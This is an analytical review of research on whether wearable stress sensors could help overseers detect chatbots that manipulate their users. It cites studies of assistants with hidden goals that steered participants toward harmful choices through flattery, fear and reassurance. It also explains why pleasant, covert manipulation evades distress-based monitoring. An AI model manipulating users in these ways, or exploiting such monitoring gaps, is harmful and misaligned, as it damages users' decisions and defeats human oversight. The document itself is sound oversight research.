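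In the more effective experiment, the researchers warned each student that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and destroy the data. They left the student to type alone, and the computer restarted after three minutes whatever the student had done. A researcher then came in and accused the student of pressing the key. Some students kept apologising, and some confessed.

With one of the better settings, skin conductance alone identified 96.8% of the samples taken under stress and wrongly rejected 2.2% of the calm ones. A related paper, Gupta, Ding and Gao's *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting*, studied people under pressure to help an attacker get into someone else's account. Their skin conductance also fluctuated involuntarily. This situation is closer to manipulation because the attacker needs the victim's cooperation.

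An AI overseer is unlikely to get error rates like these. The program had calm recordings of the same person from the same session, and the room was quiet and temperature-controlled. The calm period also came first, so anything that drifted over time would have helped the program tell the two periods apart. Gupta and Gao did not test people on another day, or people who were happy, sad or angry, and they expected the lock to reject more users in those moods.

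In their other experiment, they imitated coercion by showing the students a horror film and playing the sound of an accelerating heartbeat. Errors were more common, which they attributed to some scenes not being frightening enough. But a detector that works on a horror film is detecting fear, whatever its cause.

### Persuasion and resistance

Spelt, Westerink and colleagues (2022) also looked for the bodily effects of particular persuasive techniques. In *Psychophysiological Reactions to Persuasive Messages Deploying Persuasion Principles*, 56 people viewed messages about looking after their teeth that used scarcity (the offer is limited), commitment (you said you would), consensus (other people do it) or authority (experts recommend it). The researchers recorded heart and facial muscle activity, breathing and skin conductance.

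The recordings differed between persuasion and rest, but not between persuasion techniques. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to identify manipulation by its tactics, because an invented shortage and a dentist's sound advice are examples of different techniques. The difference between persuasion and rest doesn't help much either, since reading almost anything takes more attention than resting.

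People who scored lower on a questionnaire about their general susceptibility to persuasion had stronger skin-conductance reactions and more activity in the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile.

*Exploring physiologic reactions to persuasive information* (Spelt, Asta and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment that supports the same conclusion. This time the video about meat did persuade the 70 participants, who came away with stronger moral beliefs about the subject and stronger intentions to eat less of it. Their arousal rose while they watched, and it was higher in people whose motivations were further from the video's message.

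So the body may react more to disagreeing with a message than to accepting it. If the same is true of chatbots, alarms would come mostly from users who were resisting. People who start out opposed and are then persuaded might still react, and an overseer would particularly want to find them, but a detector would have to distinguish them from people who stay opposed.

Users' written replies show a similar pattern. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people who had seen an interface warning that their chatbot could be manipulative. When a larger share of someone's messages expressed disbelief, discomfort or hostility, their belief tended to move less toward the chatbot's hidden goal (a correlation of −0.22). Such messages were rare even with the warning, with only 1.0% expressing discomfort and 0.7% hostility.

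Being persuaded may have its own bodily sign, but the best candidate can't be used with a chatbot because it compares the heart activity of two people. Ciminaghi and Balconi (2026), in *Exploratory Study of Autonomic Synchrony and Subjective Opinion Change*, recorded pairs of people in a persuasive exchange and found that how far their heart activity converged depended on whether the two agreed about how much their opinions had changed.

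### Flattery, guilt and mixed feelings

Flattery should produce pleasure, but pleasure has no consistent effect on skin conductance. *Reviewing Physiological Measures of Implicit Consumer Response to Food* collects experiments that recorded people's skin conductance while they tasted or smelled things. Skin conductance was higher for the commercial beers and the fruit and vegetable juices that people liked less, but higher for the sweet gums and odours that they liked more. Since skin conductance doesn't reliably show whether someone likes a taste or smell, it is unlikely to identify a compliment, let alone an insincere one.

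Guilt and anxiety are unpleasant, so they should be easier to detect. The videos about meat are a rough test of guilt, because guilt and disgust help lead people to see eating meat as wrong. In the 2019 experiment, the effect on heart rate was about one beat per minute.

A manipulator can also mix fear with comfort. *Social Facilitation in Fear Appeals Creates Positive Affect* describes an experiment with frightening messages about obesity. When the messages also showed a group of people eating together, viewers felt better, their hearts slowed more and their skin conductance was lower. The messages still contained the threat, but an alarm based on skin conductance would have been less likely to detect it.

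Language models seem to use this mixture without step-by-step instructions. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told AI assistants to lead users toward worse decisions, and the assistants used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. One simulated user was wondering whether to report unethical behaviour at work. The assistant praised his father's integrity, warned that he might lose his job if he reported it, and then offered a comforting compromise that would protect his career. A real person's heart rate might have risen briefly and then settled.

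These users were language models playing characters, so they produced no physiological signals, and their behaviour is weak evidence about people. Still, they often called out assistants that openly contradicted their goals and gave in more often to subtler ones. When the assistants could plan, the simulated users accepted their recommendations in 36% of scenarios with an extra round of conversation and 15% without it. A manipulator that learned from such results would have good reason to avoid open pressure.

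### What manipulative chatbots do to real people

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 233 people. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

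One group of participants had a neutral assistant. A second group's assistant had a hidden goal. It earned 100 points for steering participants to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third group's assistant had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

Participants switched to a harmful option more often with either manipulative assistant than with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in 61.4% of cases with the hidden goal alone, 59.6% with the added strategies, and 28.3% with the neutral assistant. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the hidden goal and 35.8% for the neutral assistant.) In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order.

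The assistant with the list of strategies had many ways to upset people but seldom used the obvious ones, such as urgency and guilt. Together, those two accounted for about 5% of its replies in both the financial and emotional scenarios. Trying to make the user feel good accounted for 29.8% in the financial scenarios and 45.8% in the emotional ones. If each reply independently had a 5.4% chance of using urgency or guilt, about 43% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one such reply. But a sensor would still have to detect the reaction to a single sentence, and the harm could come from any of the other replies.

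Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful.

| Assistant | Helpful, financial | Helpful, emotional | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.1% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 86.8% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and strategies | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The last two columns probably understate how many people were suspicious, because the researchers did not ask about hidden motives and counted only those who raised the subject themselves. Real victims might be more upset than the participants, who were choosing for an imaginary person, with none of their own money or friendships at stake, and had been screened to exclude people with health conditions that might make the study distressing. The assistants all ran on one model, GPT-4o, so their tendency to use pleasant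 tactics over others could be specific to that model.

Smith and colleagues found similar trust with a newer model. People who talked to the manipulative chatbot without any warning moved an average of 15.3 points toward its harmful goal on a 100-point scale, yet rated their trust in its good intentions at 5.02 out of 7.

A model can flatter users without having a hidden goal. Smith and colleagues point out that training a model on people's preferences can inadvertently reward agreeable answers, which reinforce what users already believe and may make users more dependent on the model's advice. A user of such a model might feel better after every conversation even as her judgment gets worse.

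Neither experiment took physiological measurements. The evidence that these users were calm is that they liked and trusted the chatbots, but people can like an adviser who makes them anxious.

### Does successful manipulation cause distress?

The main objection to using distress as an oversight signal is a short argument:

1. Effective manipulation goes unnoticed.
2. Influence that people don't notice, or that pleases them, causes them no distress.
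3. A distress detector flags only people who are in distress.
4. Therefore, a distress detector misses effective manipulation.

Effective manipulation often goes unnoticed, but not always. Threats work on people who know they are being threatened. In the bookshop, a chatbot that openly labelled its favoured books "Sponsored" still sold many of them. Smith and colleagues' unwarned participants rated the chatbot's advice 4.30 out of 7 for bias, slightly above the middle of the scale, but their beliefs still changed. People can notice that advice is biased without concluding that the adviser is working against them.

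Some people may also feel pressure that they can't explain. One participant who tested an early version of the warning interface told Smith and colleagues of "the feeling that it was trying to push me", without knowing how. A sensor might help this kind of user. But the early chatbot was often so blatant that people recognised the manipulation for themselves, and the researchers made it subtler before the main experiment.

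Manipulation that a person doesn't notice can still cause distress that they do notice. The would-be whistleblower could feel frightened and blame his employer, without realising that the chatbot had exaggerated the danger. A heart-rate sensor could in principle pick up that fear, so a distress detector would not necessarily miss every covert manipulator. But its readings wouldn't show whether the danger was exaggerated.

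Distress can also come too late to reveal manipulation as it happens. A buyer may feel nothing until the subscription fees arrive, and someone who depends on a companion chatbot may be upset only when it is unavailable. The sensor would then record a reaction to the fees or the chatbot's absence rather than to the manipulation.

The claim is better supported for flattery, selective framing and omission. Sabour and colleagues' participants mostly called the manipulative assistants helpful, and people who heard lies without a warning showed little sign of unconscious alarm. Omissions may produce some signal that nobody has found, but they give the user nothing obvious to react to.

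The third premise is true by definition, which leaves open the reply that overseers could measure something other than distress, such as the excitement of being flattered, growing attachment to a chatbot, or an unusual lack of doubt. This would at least direct attention to users whom a stress alarm would miss.

Some evidence supports treating a user's lack of doubt as a sign of manipulation. Among the warned users in Smith and colleagues' study, those who more often replied without resisting moved further toward the chatbot's goal. The correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in how far people moved. Everyone in the analysis was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people would doubt an honest one more. Lower bodily reactivity in people who are easily persuaded is hard to use as a similar clue, because a person can also show little reaction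 when she is bored, already agrees, or has a loose sensor.

Good conversations produce all of these signs too. People get excited about a holiday plan, grow attached to a patient tutor and stop doubting an adviser who keeps being right. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, users called the neutral assistant helpful more often than any other, so an alarm triggered by satisfaction would have gone off most often for the assistant that was meant to help them.

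## Can stress detectors tell pressure from other kinds of arousal?

Threats, guilt and invented deadlines are the manipulation tactics most likely to upset a user, so they are the ones a sensor is most likely to detect. Many smartwatches already show their wearers a stress score, so an overseer would not need new hardware. The overseer would need to know whether the score rises specifically with pressure or with anything that excites, tires or interests the wearer.

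### Building a detector

Researchers usually record people's physiological signals during a stressful task and a calm one. They cut the recordings into short windows and label each window with the task the person was doing. They reduce each window to features, which are summary numbers such as average heart rate or the number of skin-conductance responses. They then train a classifier to predict the label from the features and test it on recordings not used in training.

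*Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) describes a public dataset that several later studies have reused. It contains recordings from chest and wrist sensors worn by 15 people, mostly men in their twenties. The participants read magazines for 20 minutes, watched funny clips for about six and a half minutes, and took a version of the Trier test before three judges presented as personnel specialists.

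Most of the features came from 60-second windows that started a quarter of a second apart. This gave about 133,000 windows, but neighbouring ones are nearly identical and all of them come from the same 15 people. The researchers trained each classifier on 14 people, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for each person (leave-one-person-out testing). The best classifier with chest sensors correctly labelled 93% of windows as stress or non-stress, and the best with wrist sensors alone labelled 88% correctly, compared with 70% for always answering "no stress".

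### Why the laboratory figures are flattering

Some of that success may have come from detecting speech. Participants talked during the stress test but not while reading or watching clips, and talking changes how people breathe. Breathing data alone gave 88% accuracy, and the most informative single feature was how much the length of the out-breath varied. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A detector that relied on signs of speech could not tell whether a voice assistant was manipulative, because users talk to honest assistants too.

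The test was also easy because the classifier only had to tell stress from rest and mild amusement, and daily life has stronger pleasures. Participants found the few minutes of funny videos hardly more arousing than the magazines. When the classifier had to separate all three states, it caught 88% of the stress windows and mistook only 2% of the rest windows for stress, but it made that mistake with 11% of the amusement windows.

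Another problem is that the labels record what people were doing, not how they felt. In *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues, 2025), 21 volunteers gave a speech, did mental arithmetic and ran on a treadmill. For the calm condition, they sat in a comfortable chair and listened to soothing sounds on noise-cancelling headphones. The classifier separated calm from stress with 89% accuracy, yet the volunteers' average ratings of their own feelings stayed in the pleasant, low-arousal range after every task, including the speech. Many of the data windows counted as correctly classified stress therefore probably came from people who did not feel very stressed.

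Detectors also miss real stress. In a small laboratory study by Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues (2026), *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol*, six adults rested, cycled hard, or faced a mock interview and arithmetic on separate days. Heart rate peaked at 176 beats per minute during cycling and 97 in the interview session. Using only the wearable data, the classifier recognised 83% of the cycling windows but only half of the psychological-stress windows, and it misclassified the other half as rest.

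Adding cortisol, measured in saliva, raised the second figure to 83%. But cortisol peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the task began, and few people will give saliva samples during a chat. The study had six participants, so all of these percentages could easily change with a larger sample.

### Watches in daily life

The Garmin watches in several of these studies use a proprietary formula to compute a stress score from 0 to 100. According to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, the watch calculates the score from heart-rate variability every three minutes and gives no score when it detects physical activity.

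*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared the score with wearers' own ratings of their stress. Students in the Netherlands wore the watch for 85 days, and four times a day their phones asked them to rate "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The study reports a sample of 781 students, of whom 730 had enough data for the stress analysis.

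The watch's stress score was almost unrelated to how stressed students felt. When a student's felt stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's score rose by 0.026 standard deviations. The score differed by about 3 points out of 100 between the bottom and top of the questionnaire scale, compared with 23 points between morning and evening. The spread between individuals implies that roughly a third of them had lower scores when they felt more stressed. Averaging the watch data over periods from 15 minutes to four hours made little difference.

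In a smaller study, *Are you stressed or just excited?*, 95 healthy students reported their moods five times a day for 28 days. Their Garmin scores rose with positive moods of moderate or high intensity and fell with calm and relaxation, but were not associated with negative moods. If chatbot users are like these students, an alarm based on this score could be more likely to go off when a user is happily planning a holiday with an honest assistant than when a dishonest one is frightening them.

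The laboratory evidence is more favourable to the watch. In a preregistered study, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people restful and mentally stressful tasks. The Garmin score clearly differed between the two, but it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate alone did better.

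Google researchers built a stress detector for a Fitbit watch whose measurements include skin conductance and skin temperature. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector was 85% accurate when tested on 87 Google employees over a week of ordinary life. The paper's other figures imply that about 15% of the labelled minutes counted as stressful, so a watch that never reported stress would have been about as accurate.

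Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. The detector's balanced accuracy was 69%. Chance would usually be 50%, but the researchers counted an alarm as correct if it came within ten minutes of a stressful period. Under that rule, the same alarms shuffled randomly through the day scored 63%, so the detector beat chance by six percentage points. In 39% of minutes, the pulse signal was too noisy to measure heart-rate variability.

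Results were worse in a field study from August 2026, *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026). The researchers first trained a program on more than two million ten-second recordings of optical pulse data from people's daily lives. They then tested it against 3,066 answers from 24 other people about whether they had felt an intense emotion at a particular moment. The program's F1 score was 0.45 or 0.46, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.46 for random guessing.

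The same program separated movement from stillness in daily life with a score of 0.88, against 0.49 for guessing. So the recordings were good enough to reveal something about the body, but they didn't reveal emotion, at least in people new to the program.

The program may have performed poorly partly because ten seconds was too short and it had only one signal. An earlier detector had also triggered many of the questions when it registered an apparent intense emotion, so some of the "no" answers were probably its false alarms. These are harder to tell from real cases than random moments would be. An overseer would face the same difficulty, because the cases worth checking are the ones that look like stress.

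### What a racing heart is evidence of

Fear usually makes the heart beat faster, but we can infer fear from a faster heartbeat only if few other states have the same effect. As psychologist Eiko Fried, one of Siepe's co-authors, says in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?*, the wearer "could be afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused."

In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management*, Neupane, Dongre and colleagues (2025) describe two researchers who used wearables that flagged possible stress events. Most of the flagged events were meaningful, but only one in five warranted an intervention. Two people aren't a representative sample, but in this study an overseer who intervened at every alarm would usually have done so unnecessarily.

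The likelihood ratio measures how much an alarm should change anyone's mind. It compares how often the detector flags people who are under pressure with how often it flags people who are not:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The odds that a user is under pressure after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the detector's likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. A detector with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3. If one user in ten is under pressure, the alarm changes the odds from 1 to 9 to about 2.3 to 9. This raises the probability of pressure from 10% to about 21%, so the user is still probably not under pressure.

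The ratio depends on what the detector has to tell stress apart from, as these laboratory results show.

| Detector | Alternative to stress | Stress flagged | Alternative flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Everything else | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues, usual threshold | Minutes without marked arousal | 75% | 29% | 2.6 |
| Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues, stricter threshold | Minutes without marked arousal | 42% | 10% | 4.2 |
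| Schmidt and colleagues | Funny clips | 88% | 11% | About 8 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Magazines | 88% | 2% | About 44 |

The classifier, the people and the stress are the same in the last two rows, but replacing magazines with mildly funny videos cuts the value of an alarm by about four-fifths. An overseer needs the equivalent figure for an absorbing conversation with an honest chatbot, which nobody has measured.

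For the Fitbit rows, the researchers labelled minutes as stressful if the recordings showed signs of arousal, wherever in the session those signs appeared. The ratios therefore describe how well the detector finds arousal that an expert can see, and pressure is only one possible cause of it. A stricter threshold makes each alarm more convincing, but the detector then misses 58% of the stressful minutes.

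Combining sensors helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated, because excitement both speeds up the heart and makes the skin sweat. If two detectors each had a ratio of 2.3 and made unrelated mistakes, an alarm from both would multiply the odds by 5.4. In the Fitbit laboratory test, skin conductance and temperature together gave a ratio of about 1.8, and adding heart rate and its variability raised it only to 2.6.

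A combination of signals might still distinguish one emotion from another, even if no single signal can. Schmidt and colleagues cite work by Kreibig and others showing that bodily responses to emotional stimuli are "to some extent specific". Kunc and colleagues, however, cite research in which the physiological response to an emotion varied greatly between people and situations. Both findings can be right, because the average responses to fear and amusement can differ even when individual responses overlap heavily.

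### Is felt stress the right standard?

Much of the evidence against these watches is that their scores disagree with questionnaires, but the questionnaires could be at fault. Siepe and colleagues used a single question, people misremember and interpret "stressed" differently, and most students gave low ratings most of the time, which left little variation for the watch to match. They also note that more than half of the raw watch scores fell in the "no stress" range and clustered at its upper limit of 25, possibly because the manufacturer wanted to avoid calling people stressed too often.

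But measurement error can't explain a result this weak. Suppose half the variation in each of the two measures, the questionnaire answers and the watch scores, was noise. The usual correction would double the association, from 0.026 to about 0.05. The same students' ratings of how well they had slept had an association of 0.26 with the sleep time their watches recorded, ten times stronger than for stress. So answers to a one-line question can correlate with a cheap watch's readings when the two measure nearly the same thing.

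A better defence is that bodily stress and felt stress are both real but different. The review *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* describes them as distinct processes that operate on different timescales and are often modestly correlated. On this view, a watch might record strain that its wearer hasn't noticed, which is what an overseer would want.

But this defence gives up the easiest way of checking the detector, which is to compare its readings with what users report. If a user says she feels fine but her watch shows stress, the cause may be hidden pressure or just coffee. Siepe and colleagues mention research in which the same model of watch showed raised stress after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch probably detected a real physical change, but no one had been putting pressure on those people.

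### Could timing narrow the causes?

An AI company has the time and text of every message, which a watch does not, so it could ignore a heart rate that was already high when the conversation began and look for changes that follow particular replies. Wearables already use some context. The Fitbit detector, for example, discards minutes that look like exercise and minutes when a loose strap or water from hand-washing seems to have disturbed the skin sensor.

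*Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025) used a driving simulator to test the value of knowing when a stressful event begins. It compared the period after each event began with control periods from matching points in time, so that slow drift over the session couldn't help the detector. The detector gave the stressful period the higher score in about 66% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores for stressful and control periods follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that makes sensitivity and specificity equal would put both at about 62%, for a likelihood ratio of 1.6.

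That is a low figure for a test in which the researchers chose the events and knew exactly when they happened, though reactions may have been mild because the simulator couldn't reproduce the danger of real driving. The researchers also acknowledge that the detector may have responded to general arousal or to the demands of the task. Knowing when an event happened can rule out causes such as climbing stairs or drinking coffee, but it can't show whether someone reacted to a bend in the road, or to an AI's reply, because it was frightening or because it was difficult.

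Asking the user is another way to find the cause. *Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations* (Neupane, Saha and colleagues, 2024) used watches that prompted people to name what had stressed them after a detected event. In 100 days, 122 participants logged more than 11,000 stressors. People will evidently answer such questions, and their answers would help an overseer discard false alarms. But users can name only the causes they know about. If a chatbot has covertly frightened a user about her pension, she will name her pension as the cause, not the chatbot.

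### A correct reading with the wrong culprit

Even if a detector could report stress without error, the overseer would still not know whether the user was already stressed or whether an honest reply had caused the stress. If a tax assistant correctly tells a freelancer that she owes £9,000, she will react sharply just after the reply, which is when an overseer would look for signs of manipulation.

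An alarm from a stress detector is weaker evidence of manipulation than of stress. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that 40% of users whom a chatbot is manipulating are stressed during the conversation, and that 20% of all other users are stressed because of the problem they came with. A detector with 70% sensitivity and specificity for stress would flag 46% of the first group and 38% of the second. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for stress but only 1.2 for manipulation. If the overseer's prior estimate of the chance of manipulation was 5%, an alarm should raise it to 6%.

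A perfect stress detector would flag exactly 40% and 20%, a ratio of 2, which would raise the 5% to under 10%. Better sensors can't improve on that, because the remaining uncertainty is about what caused the stress.

The ratio can also fall below 1. The manipulative assistants that Sabour and colleagues tested often tried to make people feel good. If such reassurance left only 10% of manipulated users stressed, compared with 20% of other users, then an alert from a perfectly accurate stress detector would halve the odds that the chatbot was manipulating the wearer.

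## How much do people differ, and do personal baselines help?

Stressful tasks raise some people's heart rates far more than others'. In *Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* (2025), Plintz, Vetter and Ifenthaler gave volunteers a colour-naming task and hard, timed mental arithmetic. Heart rate rose in all 24 people with usable recordings, by between 2 and 26 beats per minute. An alarm set to a rise of 15 beats would miss the least reactive person, but lowering it to 2 would cause false alarms whenever anyone stood up.

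### Why detectors do worse on strangers

Detectors look more accurate than they are when researchers train and test them on the same people. If researchers split all the recordings into short windows and randomly set some aside for testing, most people will have windows in both the training and test sets. The detector can then learn to recognise a person, perhaps from her resting heart rate, and label her new windows like her old ones. Leave-one-person-out testing prevents this by testing the detector on someone whose data it wasn't trained on. An overseer's detector would also start with no data from each new user.

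Plintz and colleagues' program identified stress with 77% accuracy when they shuffled their windows, but only 65% with leave-one-person-out testing. Always answering "stress" would have scored 54%, so about half of the program's apparent advantage disappeared.

In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, Shahriar (2025) used wristband recordings from three public datasets and found larger drops. *Synheart Capacity* (Debele, Ademtew and Goytom, 2026), by researchers at the company Synheart AI, reports only leave-one-person-out results. Its 21 participants did office work with and without interruptions or time pressure.

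| Study | Task | Ordinary test | Leave-one-person-out | Range across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahriar | Stress or two kinds of exercise | 96% | 71% | Wide |
| Shahriar | High or low exam scorers | 98% | 63% | Under 40% to over 85% |
| Shahriar | Mental load or rest | 99% | 50% | Wide |
| Plintz and colleagues | Stress or no stress | 77% | 65% | 39% to 94% |
| Debele and colleagues | Office stress (balanced accuracy) | Not reported | 70% | 51% to 98% |

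In the exam data, a program could seem to read a mental state when it was only recognising the person. Each of the ten students had a single label, high or low scorer, so a program that recognised the student would get every window right. Shahriar writes that the ordinary test also kept each person's data on one side of the split. That is hard to reconcile with the fall from 98% to 63%, since both tests would then have used people the program hadn't been trained on. For mental load, the published figures imply that about 63% of the windows came from the demanding task, so always answering "load" would have been more accurate than the program.

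The detectors also work better for some people than for others, which the averages don't show. In the office data, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, accuracy was below 60% for six of the 21 people and above 80% for four. Schreiber and colleagues had a similar problem with a program that had to choose between three states. Its accuracy was below 64% for three of 21 volunteers.

Some of this spread is due to chance. Plintz and colleagues had about 35 windows per person, so a detector that worked equally well on everyone would still have scored between about 49% and 81% on most individuals. The actual range was considerably wider.

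Even leave-one-person-out testing can overstate how well a model works on new people, because the person left out did the same tasks in the same laboratory as everyone else. In *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025), Xiao, Sharma and colleagues trained a standard neural network on 12 people from Schmidt and colleagues' dataset. Its balanced accuracy was 88% on other people from that dataset and 69% on healthy volunteers from another laboratory. The accuracy of the researchers' own method, which keeps only the parts of the network that matter for every person in the training data, fell less, from 86% to 82%. But when they trained it on their own laboratory data and tested it on nurses at work, its accuracy was only 62%.

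### People whose skin barely reacts

In some people, known as non-responders, skin conductance hardly changes in response to events. *Neural Control of Autonomic Arousal During Threat Anticipation* classified nine of its 69 young adults (13%) as non-responders.

The proportion of people counted as non-responders depends on the definition. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* (Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues, 2019) reviewed six months of fear-learning experiments. Those that excluded non-responders dropped between 0% and 14% of participants, and the smallest change they counted as a response varied fivefold. Milder events also produce fewer responses. In *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression*, which used coloured cues and emotional pictures, 50 of 85 people showed no measurable response in more than half of the trials. Most chatbot messages are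 probably closer in intensity to those pictures than to a threat of pain.

A person with a flat reading may still have felt something. Lonsdorf and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which one signal warned of something unpleasant and another was safe. Some participants' skin reacted no more to the warning than to the safe signal, but as a group these participants still rated the warning as clearly more frightening.

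Researchers often leave non-responders out of their analyses, so published results may describe mainly the people on whom the sensor works. An AI company that did the same would leave non-responders unmonitored.

### Health, medication and age

Anxiety can make people react similarly to threats and harmless events. Lonsdorf and colleagues examined a sample of 268 people. Those whose skin reacted more to the safe signal than to the warning averaged 40.5 on an anxiety questionnaire, while those whose skin reacted most strongly to the warning relative to the safe signal averaged 36.6. The groups' scores overlapped heavily, but the researchers also cite a meta-analysis in which patients with anxiety disorders reacted more strongly to safe signals. An anxious user might therefore trigger false alarms while talking to an honest chatbot.

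In the study with coloured cues, 46% of the patients with depression mostly failed to respond, compared with 70% of the healthy controls. Among the 35 people who did respond, patients reacted more to negative pictures and controls reacted more to the cues. A diagnosis of depression therefore doesn't show whether someone will react strongly or weakly to a given message.

Medication also changes the signal. Xiao and colleagues studied people taking methadone for opioid addiction. Their best model, trained on healthy people, had a balanced accuracy of 84% on other healthy people, 72% on patients before their daily dose and 78% on patients after it. When they trained a standard network on patients before the dose, it scored 75% on patients who had not yet taken their dose but only 63% on patients who had. The before-dose and after-dose groups were mostly different people, but the result suggests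 that a baseline recorded before a dose could mislead a few hours later.

Beta-blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the heart and blunt its rise under stress, so a heart-rate alarm could fail to go off when someone taking them is being pressured. Studies of sensor accuracy often exclude people who take beta-blockers, as both skin-tone studies below did.

Heart-rate variability tends to fall with age, and fit people usually have lower resting heart rates. A threshold that suits a 25-year-old runner may therefore be wrong for an inactive 70-year-old. The studies above are little help in estimating the size of this error because their participants were young, with an average age of 29 in Plintz and colleagues' experiment and 25 in the office data.

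Figures for neurodivergent people are scarcer still. Simon and Chetouani (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, describe earlier software for a robot that worked with autistic children. The software adjusted for culture, gender and a clinical severity score as well as for the individual child. This may be sensible in a clinic, but to do the same, a chatbot company would have to ask its users for a diagnosis.

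### Skin tone and tattoos

Findings differ on how much skin colour affects the green-light sensors in most watches. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of ten studies, in which four found lower accuracy on darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results.

One test compared a Fitbit with a chest strap on 25 people. At rest, the average error was 2.3 beats per minute for people with light skin and 3.0 for people with dark skin, not a significant difference. During hard exercise, the errors were 3.5 and 16.5. The resting figures are reassuring, and they are more relevant to a chatbot because most people sit still while they chat. But each skin-tone group had only eight or nine people.

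Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, measured pigmentation with an instrument instead of judging it by eye. Pigmentation did not significantly affect the size of the heart-rate error for an Apple or a Garmin watch, and changed it by only about one beat per minute for a third device. However, the researchers had removed extreme readings before making this comparison. People with dark skin made up 36% of the sample but produced 56% to 62% of those readings, depending on the device, as well as half of the Apple watch's unexplained gaps in data and 85% of the third device's. Extreme readings made up only 1% to 3% of the data, but an alarm triggered by unusual values would be especially sensitive to them.

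Tattoos can cause larger errors in optical heart-rate readings at rest. In *The Effect of Tattoos on Heart Rate Validity*, Navalta, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested an optical armband on 25 people. On tattooed skin, its average error was 23% at rest and 5% during running.

### How a personal baseline works

One remedy is to compare each user with herself. The system records her during ordinary conversations, preferably over several days, and calculates her average heart rate and its standard deviation. It then converts each new reading into a personal score:

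personal score = (new reading − her average) ÷ her standard deviation

Suppose Ruth's heart rate averages 62 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 4, and Tom's averages 78 with a standard deviation of 16. A frightening message raises each person's heart rate to 8 beats per minute above their own average. That is 8 ÷ 4 = 2 standard deviations for Ruth, which is unusual for her, but only 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 for Tom, which is common for him.

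The table compares a fixed alarm at 90 beats per minute with a personal alarm at a score of 2. It assumes that each person's readings follow a bell curve and that the message raises the whole curve by 8 beats per minute.

| Alarm | User | Ordinary readings flagged | Readings flagged after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ruth | Almost none | Almost none |
| Fixed | Tom | 23% | 40% |
| Personal | Ruth | 2% | 50% |
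| Personal | Tom | 2% | 7% |

The fixed alarm goes off falsely too often for Tom and misses Ruth's reactions. The personal alarm makes false alarms equally rare for both, but it protects Tom less. His heart rate would have to rise 32 beats per minute above his average to set it off, which is more than the largest average rise in Plintz and colleagues' experiment. Lowering his threshold would catch more real reactions but bring back the false alarms.

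A baseline can also be wrong from the start. If a chatbot flatters or frightens a user from the first day, her reactions become part of the baseline. Recording the baseline before she uses the chatbot avoids that problem, but then the system can't distinguish manipulation from the ordinary effects of using a chatbot. The system would also have to update the baseline when she changes medication or gets fitter, without absorbing the effects of gradually increasing manipulation.

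### What personalisation gains

Simon and Chetouani tested more elaborate personalisation on wrist recordings from the 15 people in Schmidt and colleagues' dataset. The task was to distinguish stress, amusement and a neutral state. In one version, their program looked up similar moments in the user's own recordings, without labels for what she was doing at the time. In others, the researchers trained it further on segments of the user's recordings labelled with the correct state.

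| Personal data available to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further personalisation | 84.0% |
| Unlabelled recordings | 87.9% |
| About 8 labelled windows | 88.1% |
| About 40 labelled windows | 96.2% |

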